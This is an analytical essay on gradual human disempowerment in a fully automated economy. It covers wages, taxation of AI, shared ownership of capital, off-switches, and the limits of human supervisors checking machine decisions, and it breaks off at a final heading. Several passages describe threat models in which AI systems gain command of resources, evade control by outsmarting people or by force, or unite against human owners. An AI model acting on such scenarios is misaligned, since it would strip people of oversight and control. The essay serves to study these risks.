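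The fall in workers' share of GDP is weak evidence of AI's effects so far. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes it to causes including weaker unions and factories moving abroad, and more recently automation and possibly AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) puts the latest annual decline at 1.6 percent, and at that pace the share would take about 43 years to halve. Consumer spending has stayed fairly steady as a share of GDP even as the share from work fell, since people also pay for things with dividends, pensions, benefits and credit. That loosens the link between wages and spending, though a steady total can hide a shift in spending towards people who own a lot.

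Not every economist expects AI to replace nearly all work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as a set of tasks of varying complexity, with machines able to do increasingly complex ones. If enough harder tasks always remain, people never run out of work and wages may rise forever. If the tasks run out, simulations like theirs show wages rising for a while and then collapsing before machines take over the last task, so rising wages would not prove that the danger had passed. Total automation means, by definition, that no harder tasks remain for people, so this objection concerns whether total automation will happen, not what would follow.

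### The pressure to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make it expensive for a firm to keep people in charge after automating its labour. In Andrew Critch's story of the production web, companies that stopped to check their decisions lost business to those that didn't. Firms can also copy a program as soon as they have a computer to run it on, whereas a human manager takes years to train. Employers of people must pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and meet safety rules, and few comparable rules apply to AI. Expectations can also reduce the number of trained workers. If young people think machines will soon bake all the bread, fewer of them will train as bakers, and the town may then need the machines because it has too few bakers.

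People can delegate decisions without losing control of them, though. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. They count people as permanently disempowered only if those people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of regaining it. Andon Labs' founders, for example, left nearly every decision in their San Francisco shop to an AI manager but could still close the shop.

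The founders of an experiment can afford to take control back from an AI manager. A bakery whose rivals all used AI managers might lose its customers if it went back to a human one, so its owner would have the right to take over but a strong reason never to do it. The claim about delegation is therefore mostly about how much it would cost to take control back.

The handover may also be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models two ways in which machines could displace people. Firms that mix people and machines can cut the human share gradually as AI improves. But if each firm uses only people or only machines, a small improvement in AI can displace all the human firms at once. Suppose a loaf costs $1.00 to make in a human bakery and $1.01 in an automated one, so people bake all the town's bread. If the automated bakery then cuts its cost by two cents a loaf, people may soon bake none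 of it. A labour share that falls by a point a year could give very little warning of such a sudden loss.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the first, relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps much better off than now, thanks to investments, benefits or a basic income, but they direct an ever smaller part of the economy. Eventually most economic activity might be building computing infrastructure and running calculations that no person wants or understands. Walter could still get his rye on Sundays, but he would have no say in whether the next power station supplied homes or data centres.

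In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. Machines might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or firms might stop maintaining food supply chains because other customers paid more. Some things, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters, could still be very cheap, so a person might have plenty of entertainment but too little food.

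Some critics of the paper accept that people would lose influence relative to AI but deny that this would be a disaster. Europe's landed aristocrats lost much of their power to industrialists, yet many of them stayed comfortable, and few people now regret the change. A peaceful decline in humanity's share of influence could also be fair if AI systems turned out to have interests that matter morally. On this view, the law would protect people from far more powerful machines, much as it already protects each person from everybody else combined.

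The parallel with the aristocrats is weaker than it looks because they lost influence to other people, who ate the same food and wanted courts and property rights for themselves. Anyone who relies on the parallel has to explain why the laws that protect people would last in a machine economy.

### An economy without human customers

The companies in Critch's story could keep going without human customers. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) shows more generally how an economy could do this. Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and work, and machines as objects that firms buy and use. Korinek treats both as entities that supply work and absorb output. People absorb food and machines absorb electricity, but he says "the basic economic function is the same" (quoted in Darden School of Business, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*).

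In the model, output depends on human work, machine work and something nobody can make more of, such as land. All of it goes to one of two places:

output = what people absorb + what machines absorb

The numbers of people and machines each grow or shrink over time. In the equation, the part that people absorb can be zero.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people do no work, the amount of land is fixed, and *N* machines produce 100 × √*N* units of goods a year, so each extra machine adds less than the last. Each machine uses 2 units a year for power and repairs, and each household needs 5.

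| Machines | Output | Used by machines | Left for people | Households it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 160 |
| 625 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 1,600 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 800 | 160 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Up to 625 machines, adding machines lets the economy support more households. Beyond that, each extra machine uses up more than it adds. Output is highest with 2,500 machines, so the economy would look very successful judged by GDP alone, even though it would support nobody.

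Korinek calls the set of possible long-run combinations the absorption frontier. An economy's place on it depends on who commands the resources. Machines could come to command them without being conscious. They could do so within the ordinary property system if they started out with assets, produced more than people did, or reinvested more patiently. They could also do so outside it, by outsmarting people or by force, as computer viruses already do.

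The model shows that such an economy is possible, but not that it is likely. Critics of the disempowerment argument dispute its claim that people lose influence along with their wages. They argue that because AI workers are easy to copy, competition among the copies would push an AI's pay down to the cost of the computing it runs on, leaving it nothing to spend on itself. People would then hold all the spare money, and even an economy that mostly built chips would be building them for people. Defenders answer that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and keep growing. The defenders seem right about this, so what matters is whether any person ever takes the profits out, which nobody did in Critch's production web.

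Korinek thinks the danger comes from scarce resources, so two of his remedies address scarcity directly. He proposes a regular subsistence income and property rights reserved for people, which might mean farmland that no machine could buy. He also proposes steering the technology itself.

### What history shows about leverage

Strikes are the simplest example of workers having influence because they are needed. In 2023, when film studios still needed writers, the Writers Guild of America struck partly over AI and won some limits on how studios could use it. A strike by workers whom machines had already replaced would not stop production, so workers who want lasting protection have to win it while employers still need them.

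Workers can have little influence over production even when it needs their work. In Britain between about 1790 and 1830, a period economists call Engels' Pause, output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated. Power looms were replacing hand-weavers, who had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, treat this as a warning about AI. The displaced workers eventually found jobs in the mechanised factories, but a fully automated economy would have no such jobs, so a similar pause might not end.

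The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more inclusive because rulers depended on their subjects for labour, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues add the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments needed an educated workforce, invested in schools, and gave way to democracy about two generations later.

This pattern has large exceptions. The Soviet Union needed educated workers and a mass army as much as any state did, yet it stayed a dictatorship for most of its seventy years. Plantation owners depended entirely on enslaved workers, who had no say over what they grew. In both cases, those in power could stop people from withholding their work. The history therefore supports a weaker version of the first claim, that being needed helps people who are also free to refuse work. Even on this version, people would lose influence under full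 automation, because refusing to work gives them little leverage when nobody needs their work.

#### Living on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from a resource such as oil, without much help from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states. They tax people lightly, so people have less reason to demand a say, and rulers can use the income to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state living on the profits of AI would become similarly unresponsive to its citizens.

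Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a rich country with extensive public services. It is a better example of relative disempowerment, since most of its citizens live comfortably but have very little say over their government.

Norway doesn't fit the analogy well. It has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had elections, independent courts and strong unions before it had oil, so institutions that people built while their work was needed can apparently survive a windfall. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work and pay a lot of tax, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if that were no longer true.

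No oil state has stopped needing human work. Saudi Arabia relies on millions of foreign workers, and even the harshest ruler needs police and soldiers, who might refuse an order. A government with automated police would be free of that check too. In this respect, judging by the oil states would lead us to underestimate the danger of people losing influence.

### Everyone a pensioner

The claim that economies serve people because they need their work doesn't seem to account for people who don't work. Walter is retired, and he still has a pension, medical care and bread. Rich countries also support disabled people who have never been able to work. Production would continue without this support. Fairness, family feeling, law and votes sustain the support, and they might still do so if production needed nobody's work.

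I think this reply is right that usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people, but it shows less than it seems to about a society in which nobody works. Walter paid for other people's pensions when he was working. The people who pay for his now have leverage because their work is needed, and they have reasons to defend his pension because they expect to need their own and many have parents like him. If everyone were a pensioner, there would be no working majority to support them. They would also have less to fall back on. A baker who loses her savings still has her wages, but Walter might have nothing if he lost his pension.

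People would still have votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a special kind of corporation for AI agents and answers the charge that this would speed up disempowerment. It argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can concentrate redistribution on those who lose their jobs. This is a reply to the claim that governments won't correct the economy. Voting might even work better than it does now in one way, because an electorate that lived entirely on transfers would agree on keeping those transfers.

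Kulveit and colleagues describe this difficulty as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. If the government handed out the wealth that AI produces, people would depend on it for their living, while it would no longer depend on them for taxes. People would need elections to work more than they do now, but would have lost some of the leverage that backs elections. A baker who campaigns against the government today can live on her wages, but without them she would rely on that government to pay her rent.

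### Machines that act for their owners

Other critics dispute the claim that people lose influence when they hand over decisions. If each AI does what its user wants, they argue, people could have their AI invest, bargain and lobby for them, and it would warn them if their influence were slipping. On this view, the real dangers are AI systems that seek power for themselves and a few people owning everything, and gradual disempowerment adds little to those dangers.

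Defenders of the argument answer that an AI has to serve a particular person or institution. If a ministry's AI serves the ministry as an institution, the minister may end up signing whatever it produces. If it serves the minister personally, the minister has power that hundreds of officials used to share. People can also keep a title long after losing the power that came with it. The British tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it.

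The example of the king only partly supports the idea of a slow drift, because English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than a series of small conveniences. Parliament fought and executed Charles I, and its supporters later drove out James II. That looks more like the violent AI takeover described in older warnings.

Good advice may not be enough either. Leaders often choose bad advisers when good ones are available. Rival firms or governments that all saw the danger might still fail to slow down together because they couldn't agree on how to share the gains from doing so. And if a less obedient AI were faster or cheaper than the most obedient one, some firms would knowingly buy it.

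Still, loyal AI systems would make a large difference, because without them people would have to keep up with the economy unaided. Kulveit and colleagues themselves want AI delegates that could represent individuals faithfully at machine speed. Such delegates would be most useful to people who had property or votes for them to use.

### Would people put up with it?

In the gradual scenarios, each loss of influence makes the next one easier, and nothing corrects the drift. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios leave out the opposite feedback, in which a loss provokes people to organise. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Protesters have already gone on hunger strike over AI, and others have tried to sabotage models by corrupting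 their training data. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

Countries would also react differently. The European Union has a long tradition of social insurance and market regulation, and China's Communist Party can restrict a technology by order, so Jedlička thinks a uniform worldwide loss of influence is unlikely. The "social singularity" of the title is the point at which the expectation of extremely advanced AI alone causes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives.

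This is a fair criticism of the scenarios, which give little space to conflict, but it is less reassuring about how the conflict would end. The machine-breakers didn't stop mechanization, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider unrest, but they fear that a state with enough AI could predict and shut down protests.

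Resistance is likely to work best early, while strikes can still stop production and police officers can still refuse to clear protesters from the street. A sudden switch to machine-only firms would probably provoke more anger than a slow one, but protesters would have less bargaining power after the switch.

### Taxing the machines

Governments that could no longer tax wages might tax AI instead. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how the old tax base would shrink. If *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their work when their pay after tax falls, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

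*s* / (1 + *εs*).

When *ε* is 0.5, the limit is 40 percent of output if workers receive half of output, and 9.5 percent if they receive a tenth. Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes while people are still the main customers, and later tax AI capital directly.

A token tax is a consumption tax of this sort. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Under the proposal from Irwin and colleagues, a company that charged $1 for tokens would owe ten cents at a 10 percent rate. To prevent misreporting, the cloud firms that run the models would check the companies' numbers. They would first estimate the token count from outside the model. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate for that type of model and, as a last resort, inspect the model's internal workings.

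The tax revenue would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so countries without AI companies would also collect some. That is an advantage over taxing profits, which multinational companies can move to low-tax countries. But people could avoid the tax by running models on their own computers, and the countries that lead in AI might block it.

Token taxes could plausibly pay for benefits, but they would do less about disempowerment. Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt sales between businesses because taxing those sales discourages investment. Companies that traded only with other automated companies would then pay no token tax, even though their activity no longer serves people.

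A token tax has one advantage over oil revenue. A government that relies on consumption taxes needs people who can afford to consume, so it has a reason to look after them. That reason weakens if people's money comes from the government, because the government would only be taxing back its own payments.

Korinek and Lockwood also model the extreme case, in which an AI entity owns all the capital and spends part of the output on its own goals. People live entirely on a tax on the remainder, and the AI reinvests what is left. A higher tax rate gives people more now but leaves less to reinvest. In the simplest version, the best rate is 1 − *β*, where *β* is how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. If *β* is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent.

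Suppose the AI entity has capital of 1,000, which grows to 1,200 after a year's production, minus the entity's own spending. A 4 percent tax on the 1,200 gives people 48 and leaves 1,152, so their income rises by about 15 percent a year. A 20 percent tax gives them 240 but leaves only 960, so their income falls by 4 percent a year. By the tenth year, the lower rate gives people more income. If they care more about keeping their consumption even over time, the best rate is about 11 percent.

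The arithmetic depends on someone being able to collect the tax. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why an AI that people no longer controlled would let them tax it. If people did control it, taxing capital would not be radical, since most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits, and these taxes help people accept the system as legitimate.

This makes the timing of a tax more important than its rate. A government that still needs its citizens has good reasons to enact the tax, set up audits and perhaps buy shares in AI companies on their behalf. Irwin and colleagues want such laws in place before governments lose the incentive to pass them. Kulveit and colleagues also support progressive taxes on AI revenue, but expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. A country that restrained its AI while others didn't could fall behind, and the richest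 economies might then be those where people had the least say.

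## Would owning the machines give people control of them?

A government that still needs its citizens could tax AI companies and also make its citizens owners, so that they would have an income and some say over production once nobody needed their work. How much say they had would depend on what they owned and what they could do with it.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals for sharing the output of an automated economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they take to include full robotics.) They ask how far each proposal gives people control of the capital as well as the income from it, leaving aside how much money a government would raise and how.

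### From gifts to off-switches

Suppose a town's automated bakery makes a profit, which could pay for more ovens or for a data centre that does calculations for other machines. Under nearly every proposal, people have money and can get the bakery to make more rye bread by buying it. The proposals differ in who can choose between the ovens and the data centre.

Under philanthropy, only the owners of the machines can choose. They give everyone else part of their income each year, perhaps because each owner wants to stay on good terms with the other owners, who expect these gifts. A shock or a new deal among the owners could end the gifts, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such giving.

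Universal basic income is a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. People who live on it can influence the choice only by electing politicians who tax and regulate companies. The politicians could ban the data centre, but the bakery's owners could then build it in another country.

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. If it holds shares in the bakery, officials can vote for directors who prefer ovens. The fund keeps its votes even if the company moves abroad, along with its dividends, the part of the profit that a company pays to shareholders. But people can act only through the officials they elect.

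Universal basic capital gives assets such as shares directly to people, perhaps with limits on selling them. Each household can then vote on the directors and collect dividends without going through the government, though non-voting shares would provide only the income. More generous terms might let small shareholders veto certain changes in company policy.

Trammell and Ho caution that control has more than one dimension. If a town fund owns all 1,000 shares in the bakery, one official can quickly replace the directors, whereas if 1,000 households own one share each, 501 of them have to agree. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively could therefore give people more control over production than scattered shares would, though Trammell and Ho think either gives them more than a basic income would.

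At the far end of their scale, people own particular machines, each with a device that lets its owner direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish, and that a botched version would put critical infrastructure at immense risk. Switching off a machine is meant to work like a strike. Suppose each of the 1,000 households could turn off a thousandth of the town's ovens. If 300 households did so in protest at the data centre, bread output would fall by 30 percent, and whoever ran the bakery would have a reason to bargain. A household acting alone could barely affect the supply.

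The protesters would also go short of bread, much as strikers lose wages. They would need working switches, so if the bakery's software maintained the ovens, people would have to test the switches themselves by occasionally shutting down some ovens.

A government could instead hand out cash and let people buy shares or a family farm if they wanted. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might hand out capital directly. People who are used to living on wages might save too little. Wide ownership also protects other people, because a few very rich people with self-replicating drones could dominate everyone else, and individual buyers might not take that into account. Finally, the state may be able to invest, vote or install switches more efficiently than millions of small owners.

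### Owning without directing

Shareholders already own many large companies that they do not run. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described this separation of ownership and control in a 1932 book on the modern corporation. At American Telephone and Telegraph, for example, the largest shareholder owned less than 1 percent of the shares. In companies like that, the managers in effect chose the directors whose job was to supervise them.

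Small shareholders have little reason to object when a manager takes too much. Suppose the bakery's manager takes an extra $10,000 a year, and anyone who spent an evening with the accounts would notice. Stopping it would gain each of the 1,000 households only $10 a year, so few of them would bother. The manager would be willing to spend several evenings hiding it, because he keeps the full $10,000.

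In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren (2024) argues that investors today can usually prevent only the worst abuses, because managers know the business far better and investors spread their attention over many companies. Beren expects this problem to get much worse when AI runs the companies. AI managers would also think faster than their shareholders, coordinate better with each other and work in new industries that few people understood. People could therefore lose practical control well before they lost ownership.

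AI could also reduce the problem by saving owners time. A household's personal agent could read the accounts of every company the household partly owned and vote the household's shares. The household would need a good agent, though, and people in Project Deal couldn't tell when theirs was the weaker one. If the agent voted on the directors of the company that made it, that company would be supervising itself.

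Andon Labs' founders can step in at their San Francisco shop because there are few of them and they follow the results. A thousand households that jointly owned the shop would have the same legal powers, but they would first have to notice a problem and agree on what to do.

Even public ownership of all capital might leave people with little direct control. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, describes a state that owns all the capital and lets AI entrepreneurs compete, invent products and trade with each other. People would receive cash, choose what to consume and vote, but make no decisions about production. Such an economy might respond well to what people buy, but their authority over its objectives would depend entirely on elections.

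### Who would end up with the capital?

Trammell and Patel are mainly concerned with inequality. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past, because a worker can use only so many tools. As the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied, so the share of income going to owners could approach 100 percent. Without strong taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the heirs of those who were richest at the start, or at least to those among them who saved the most and invested best.

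Beren expects AI systems to end up with most of the capital. The landed aristocracy lost its dominance in a similar way, because most of the growth came from factories and railways instead of farmland.

Owners can lose influence without anyone taking their property. Suppose people own half of all capital and their half grows by 3 percent a year, while the other half, in new industries that AI runs, grows by 30 percent. People's share of all capital would shrink each year.

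| Years | People's capital | Other capital | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 5 | 58 | 186 | 24% |
| 10 | 67 | 689 | 9% |
| 20 | 90 | 9,502 | 1% |

After ten years people are about a third richer but own only about 9 percent of the capital, so the new industries could outbid them for land and electricity, as in the production web. But if the fast half grew by 6 percent a year instead of 30, people would still own 43 percent after ten years.

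People who own capital could charge new industries for using it, but they probably couldn't collect all the value those industries create. Suppose they own every site where a bakery could operate and rent the sites to independent AI firms for $100 a day. A firm that could pay up to $130 keeps $30, and the owners can't get that too unless they know what each site is worth to each firm. Feudal landlords could take almost everything a tenant didn't need to live on because a field's yield was fairly predictable. Nobody can predict a new industry that well. The firms reinvest what they keep, so the original owners' share shrinks with every round of growth. If it shrank by 1 percent a round, it would halve in about 69 rounds. Beren thinks the actual loss is much larger, since established owners probably capture less than half of the value in a changing economy.

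The two forecasts differ largely over whether AI can own things. In Trammell and Patel's economy, an AI entrepreneur is itself capital, so if one owner misses out on the $30, another owner gets it, whereas in Beren's forecast the AI firm keeps the $30. Governments could influence which happens. For example, giving AI agents assets that a court could seize would also give them something to reinvest.

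Beren sees little commercial reason to build fully independent agents, and expects them to come from mistakes, malicious people or a gradual increase in autonomy. Beren proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, but would still accept limited agents that carry out one business process.

Economists have also criticized Trammell and Patel's argument. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht found it hard to follow because it combines so many factors, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much returns differ between investors. Albrecht uses a basic growth model to ask which assumptions the conclusions need.

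### Could index funds keep up?

In the dilution example, people fall behind because they own only the slow-growing half. If they owned half of everything, they would keep a 50 percent share however fast any industry grew, as long as they saved as much as other owners. Index funds, which buy a little of every company on a list, seem to offer this kind of ownership.

But most index funds buy only companies listed on a stock exchange, and companies often grow fastest before they are listed. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of assets such as secret technology. Small investors can't judge the value of secret technology, and a company can't explain it to them without revealing the secret.

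Anthropic, for example, started in 2021 and first sold shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Its expected value by then was $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Public investors can gain from any later growth, but the founders, staff and private investors had already taken the earlier gains.

Suppose listed companies are worth 100 and private start-ups 10, and the public owns all the listed companies through an index fund. The start-ups grow to 100 before they list, while the listed companies grow to 110. The public's share of corporate wealth falls from 91 percent to 52 percent. Once the start-ups list, the fund can buy their shares, but only at the higher price.

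The public has some indirect exposure to private firms, since listed companies such as Microsoft own stakes in private ones such as OpenAI. A sovereign wealth fund could be large enough to invest in start-ups directly. Trammell and Patel also suggest letting banks invest people's savings more freely and taxing private companies at a higher rate than listed ones. None of this would help much with firms that need hardly any outside money. Beren points out that many fast-growing companies have financed themselves largely from their own profits, leaving investors little to buy.

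Index funds are better at protecting people's income than their authority. The fund's manager normally casts the shareholder votes, and a manager that holds thousands of companies has little reason to look closely at any one of them.

### Would property rights hold?

A share is worth something only while a court will enforce the owner's claim, so universal basic capital depends on the state too. Trammell and Ho liken state enforcement of payments to an agreement among the rich. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect act against him, because their own taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay. This arrangement could last indefinitely, but the rich could also renegotiate it. Beren's forecast of a slow, comfortable decline also assumes peace, but if people took all the surplus that independent AI systems produced, those systems would have a reason to unite against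 them.

Trammell and Patel think that people could have power over an economy that didn't need them if they were able to disrupt it. They suggest that a society could deliberately preserve some leverage for its citizens, just as people had to start going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit. Their extreme example is the threat of releasing an engineered virus, but they hope for something milder that would still let people demand a say. Someone who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment under the essay that viruses endanger people more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and that such a state might also prefer to have fewer dangerous people around.

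Off-switches avoid that objection because they affect the machines directly, but the share of capital they cover can also be diluted. If people had switches on the slow half of the capital in the earlier example, after ten years they could shut down only 9 percent of the total. That might be enough if it included the electricity grid. Otherwise a law would have to require switches on new machines as companies built them, including in countries that would rather attract the investment.

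### When a few people own or control most of it

Most people would enter an automated economy owning very little of it. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that households held. The next 9 percent owned 39 percent, and the poorest half owned 1 percent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or owe more than they own. Much of what poorer families own is their home, which contributes nothing to making robots or computers.

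Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect that after full automation the figure for income could settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved the same proportion and earned the same returns. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The rich usually save more and earn higher returns, so the figure could keep rising.

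Control can be more concentrated than ownership. Elon Musk holds about 85 percent of the votes at SpaceX, which also develops AI, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Ordinary investors get one vote per share, but Musk owns most of a class of shares with ten votes each. Texas law also lets the company block lawsuits by shareholders who together own less than 3 percent of the stock, a stake worth at least $45 billion at the expected valuation of at least $1.5 trillion. In 2025 Musk said he wanted enough control over his other large company, Tesla, to keep it on course, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". SpaceX's rules would make it nearly impossible for shareholders to remove him.

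Anthropic has separated control from ownership more completely. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold, through a company they formed, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters but no claim on profits. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder gets one vote on how to use the special share, so a few people could decide a shareholder vote if they agreed. The founders' percentage of the votes also doesn't shrink if the company issues more shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. A basic-capital scheme that gave every citizen ordinary Anthropic shares would therefore give them very little say, though they would receive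 any dividends the company paid.

Anthropic insulates its leaders because investors might otherwise push it to put profit ahead of its mission. That concern has some force, because in Andrew Critch's story of the production web, competition punishes any board that slows its company down, and a board that shareholders couldn't dismiss would at least face one less source of pressure. But the public has to trust the judgement of a few founders and trustees, and can't replace them if they are wrong.

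In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which a few AI companies, mainly in the United States and China, absorb industries such as energy and logistics and become part of the security state. They could then punish a country or a rival firm by cutting off its access to AI, in effect a strike by the owners. They would also have no incentive to support a basic income, since they would no longer need workers. Carvalho recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions to prevent this.

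A milder version is also possible. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the best case as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where everyone lives very well but people without a lot of capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.

Trammell and Patel would prevent extreme inequality with a steep tax on large fortunes, especially inherited ones. The hardest part would be keeping capital from leaving. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the lower-tax country will have twice as much as the other after about a decade. At 100 percent, which self-replicating factories might make possible, this will take a year. Governments would have to coordinate on the tax, but the country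 that attracted the most capital might soon become too powerful for the others to sanction.

### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

The most ambitious American proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders in June. His bill would make large AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Paying out 5 percent a year would give every American a little over $1,000. By comparison, Alaska's oil-funded Permanent Fund paid each resident $1,000 in 2025.

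Sanders's bill would also give the public some control. According to the summary *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a commission of seven would manage the fund and vote its shares, with a mandate to consider worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial soundness. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Half of the votes is enough to block a resolution that needs a majority, but not to pass one alone. The public's control would be indirect, because citizens would elect politicians, who would pick commissioners, who would vote for directors, who would hire managers, and the managers might leave most decisions to AI. But the bill would at least give specific people the job of using the votes, which would not happen if the shares were scattered across millions of households.

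Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a much smaller stake. Six companies would each give the government 5 percent of their shares, worth around $800 billion in total, or about $2,400 per American. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, object that this fund would run out. They prefer a permanent one like Norway's, whose returns now contribute more to the Norwegian government's budget than oil does. A 5 percent stake would also give the government few votes, though it could still regulate the companies.

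Other politicians have gone no further than plans and studies. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund. Columbia Gorge News reported that none existed by June 2026, although he had said his administration would look into taking a stake in AI firms. Governor Gavin Newsom told California officials to study universal basic capital, according to Gizmodo. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a national AI dividend fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

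Anthropic has begun its own version. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that could donate to charities or pay particular groups directly. The board can add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. A share that grows with the company partly addresses dilution. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which puts it near the philanthropy end of Trammell and Ho's scale. In October the company had not yet explained how it would govern the fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

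Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead. He then said he intended to give every child in America one share in SpaceX, as Mint's *Safety net cue* reported. If it were an ordinary share, each child would have one vote, and Musk would still have more votes than all the other shareholders combined.

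## What would people still do, and could they overrule the system?

Shares, votes and off-switches help people only if they know when to use them. Before anyone can vote against the bakery's directors, somebody has to notice that Harbour is getting too little bread. Laws and company policies usually give the job of noticing such problems to a human supervisor, who checks a machine's decisions and can overrule them. Nobody would manage production from day to day in a total automation economy, but a town could still appoint people to check the system from outside.

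### One supervisor, 4,000 decisions

Suppose the town's system makes 4,000 decisions a day about who gets what, such as moving flour between districts, swapping Walter's rye for white bread or turning down a household's request for gluten-free loaves. The supervisor needs three minutes to open a decision's record, see what data the system had and judge whether the decision makes sense. In an eight-hour day without a break she can check 160 decisions, or 4 percent. If 40 of the day's decisions are wrong, a random 160 will include one or two of the errors on average, and none on about one day in five.

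Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, sees the same problem in email. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he said that the people who oversee Gmail's spam-protection algorithms review many cases on a tight schedule and may not be good at judging whether to ban an account.

Plenty of people would have the time to supervise, so the town could hire 25 supervisors and check every decision, but that could leave it worse off. Suppose the supervisors judge both good and bad decisions correctly 95 percent of the time. They would fix 38 of the 40 errors, but they would also overturn 198 of the 3,960 good decisions, so the town would end the day with 200 wrong decisions instead of 40. Checking everything helps only if the supervisors almost never overturn a good decision, or if the system's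 errors do much more harm than theirs.

Random checks are better for measuring the system. Over 25 working days, one supervisor would check 4,000 decisions and find about 40 errors if she recognised them all. She could then tell the town that the error rate was probably between 0.7 and 1.3 percent, and she would notice within days if it tripled. These checks would inform the town, but they would not help most of the households that the system has wronged.

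Those households often know that something is wrong before any supervisor does. If half of the 40 complained, along with 60 people who had no good reason to, the supervisor would have 80 cases to check, which would take half a day. Checking complaints finds errors far more efficiently than checking cases at random, but it only finds errors that people can see, so nobody in Harbour would complain about a flour share that had been slightly too low for years.

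### How well people check machines

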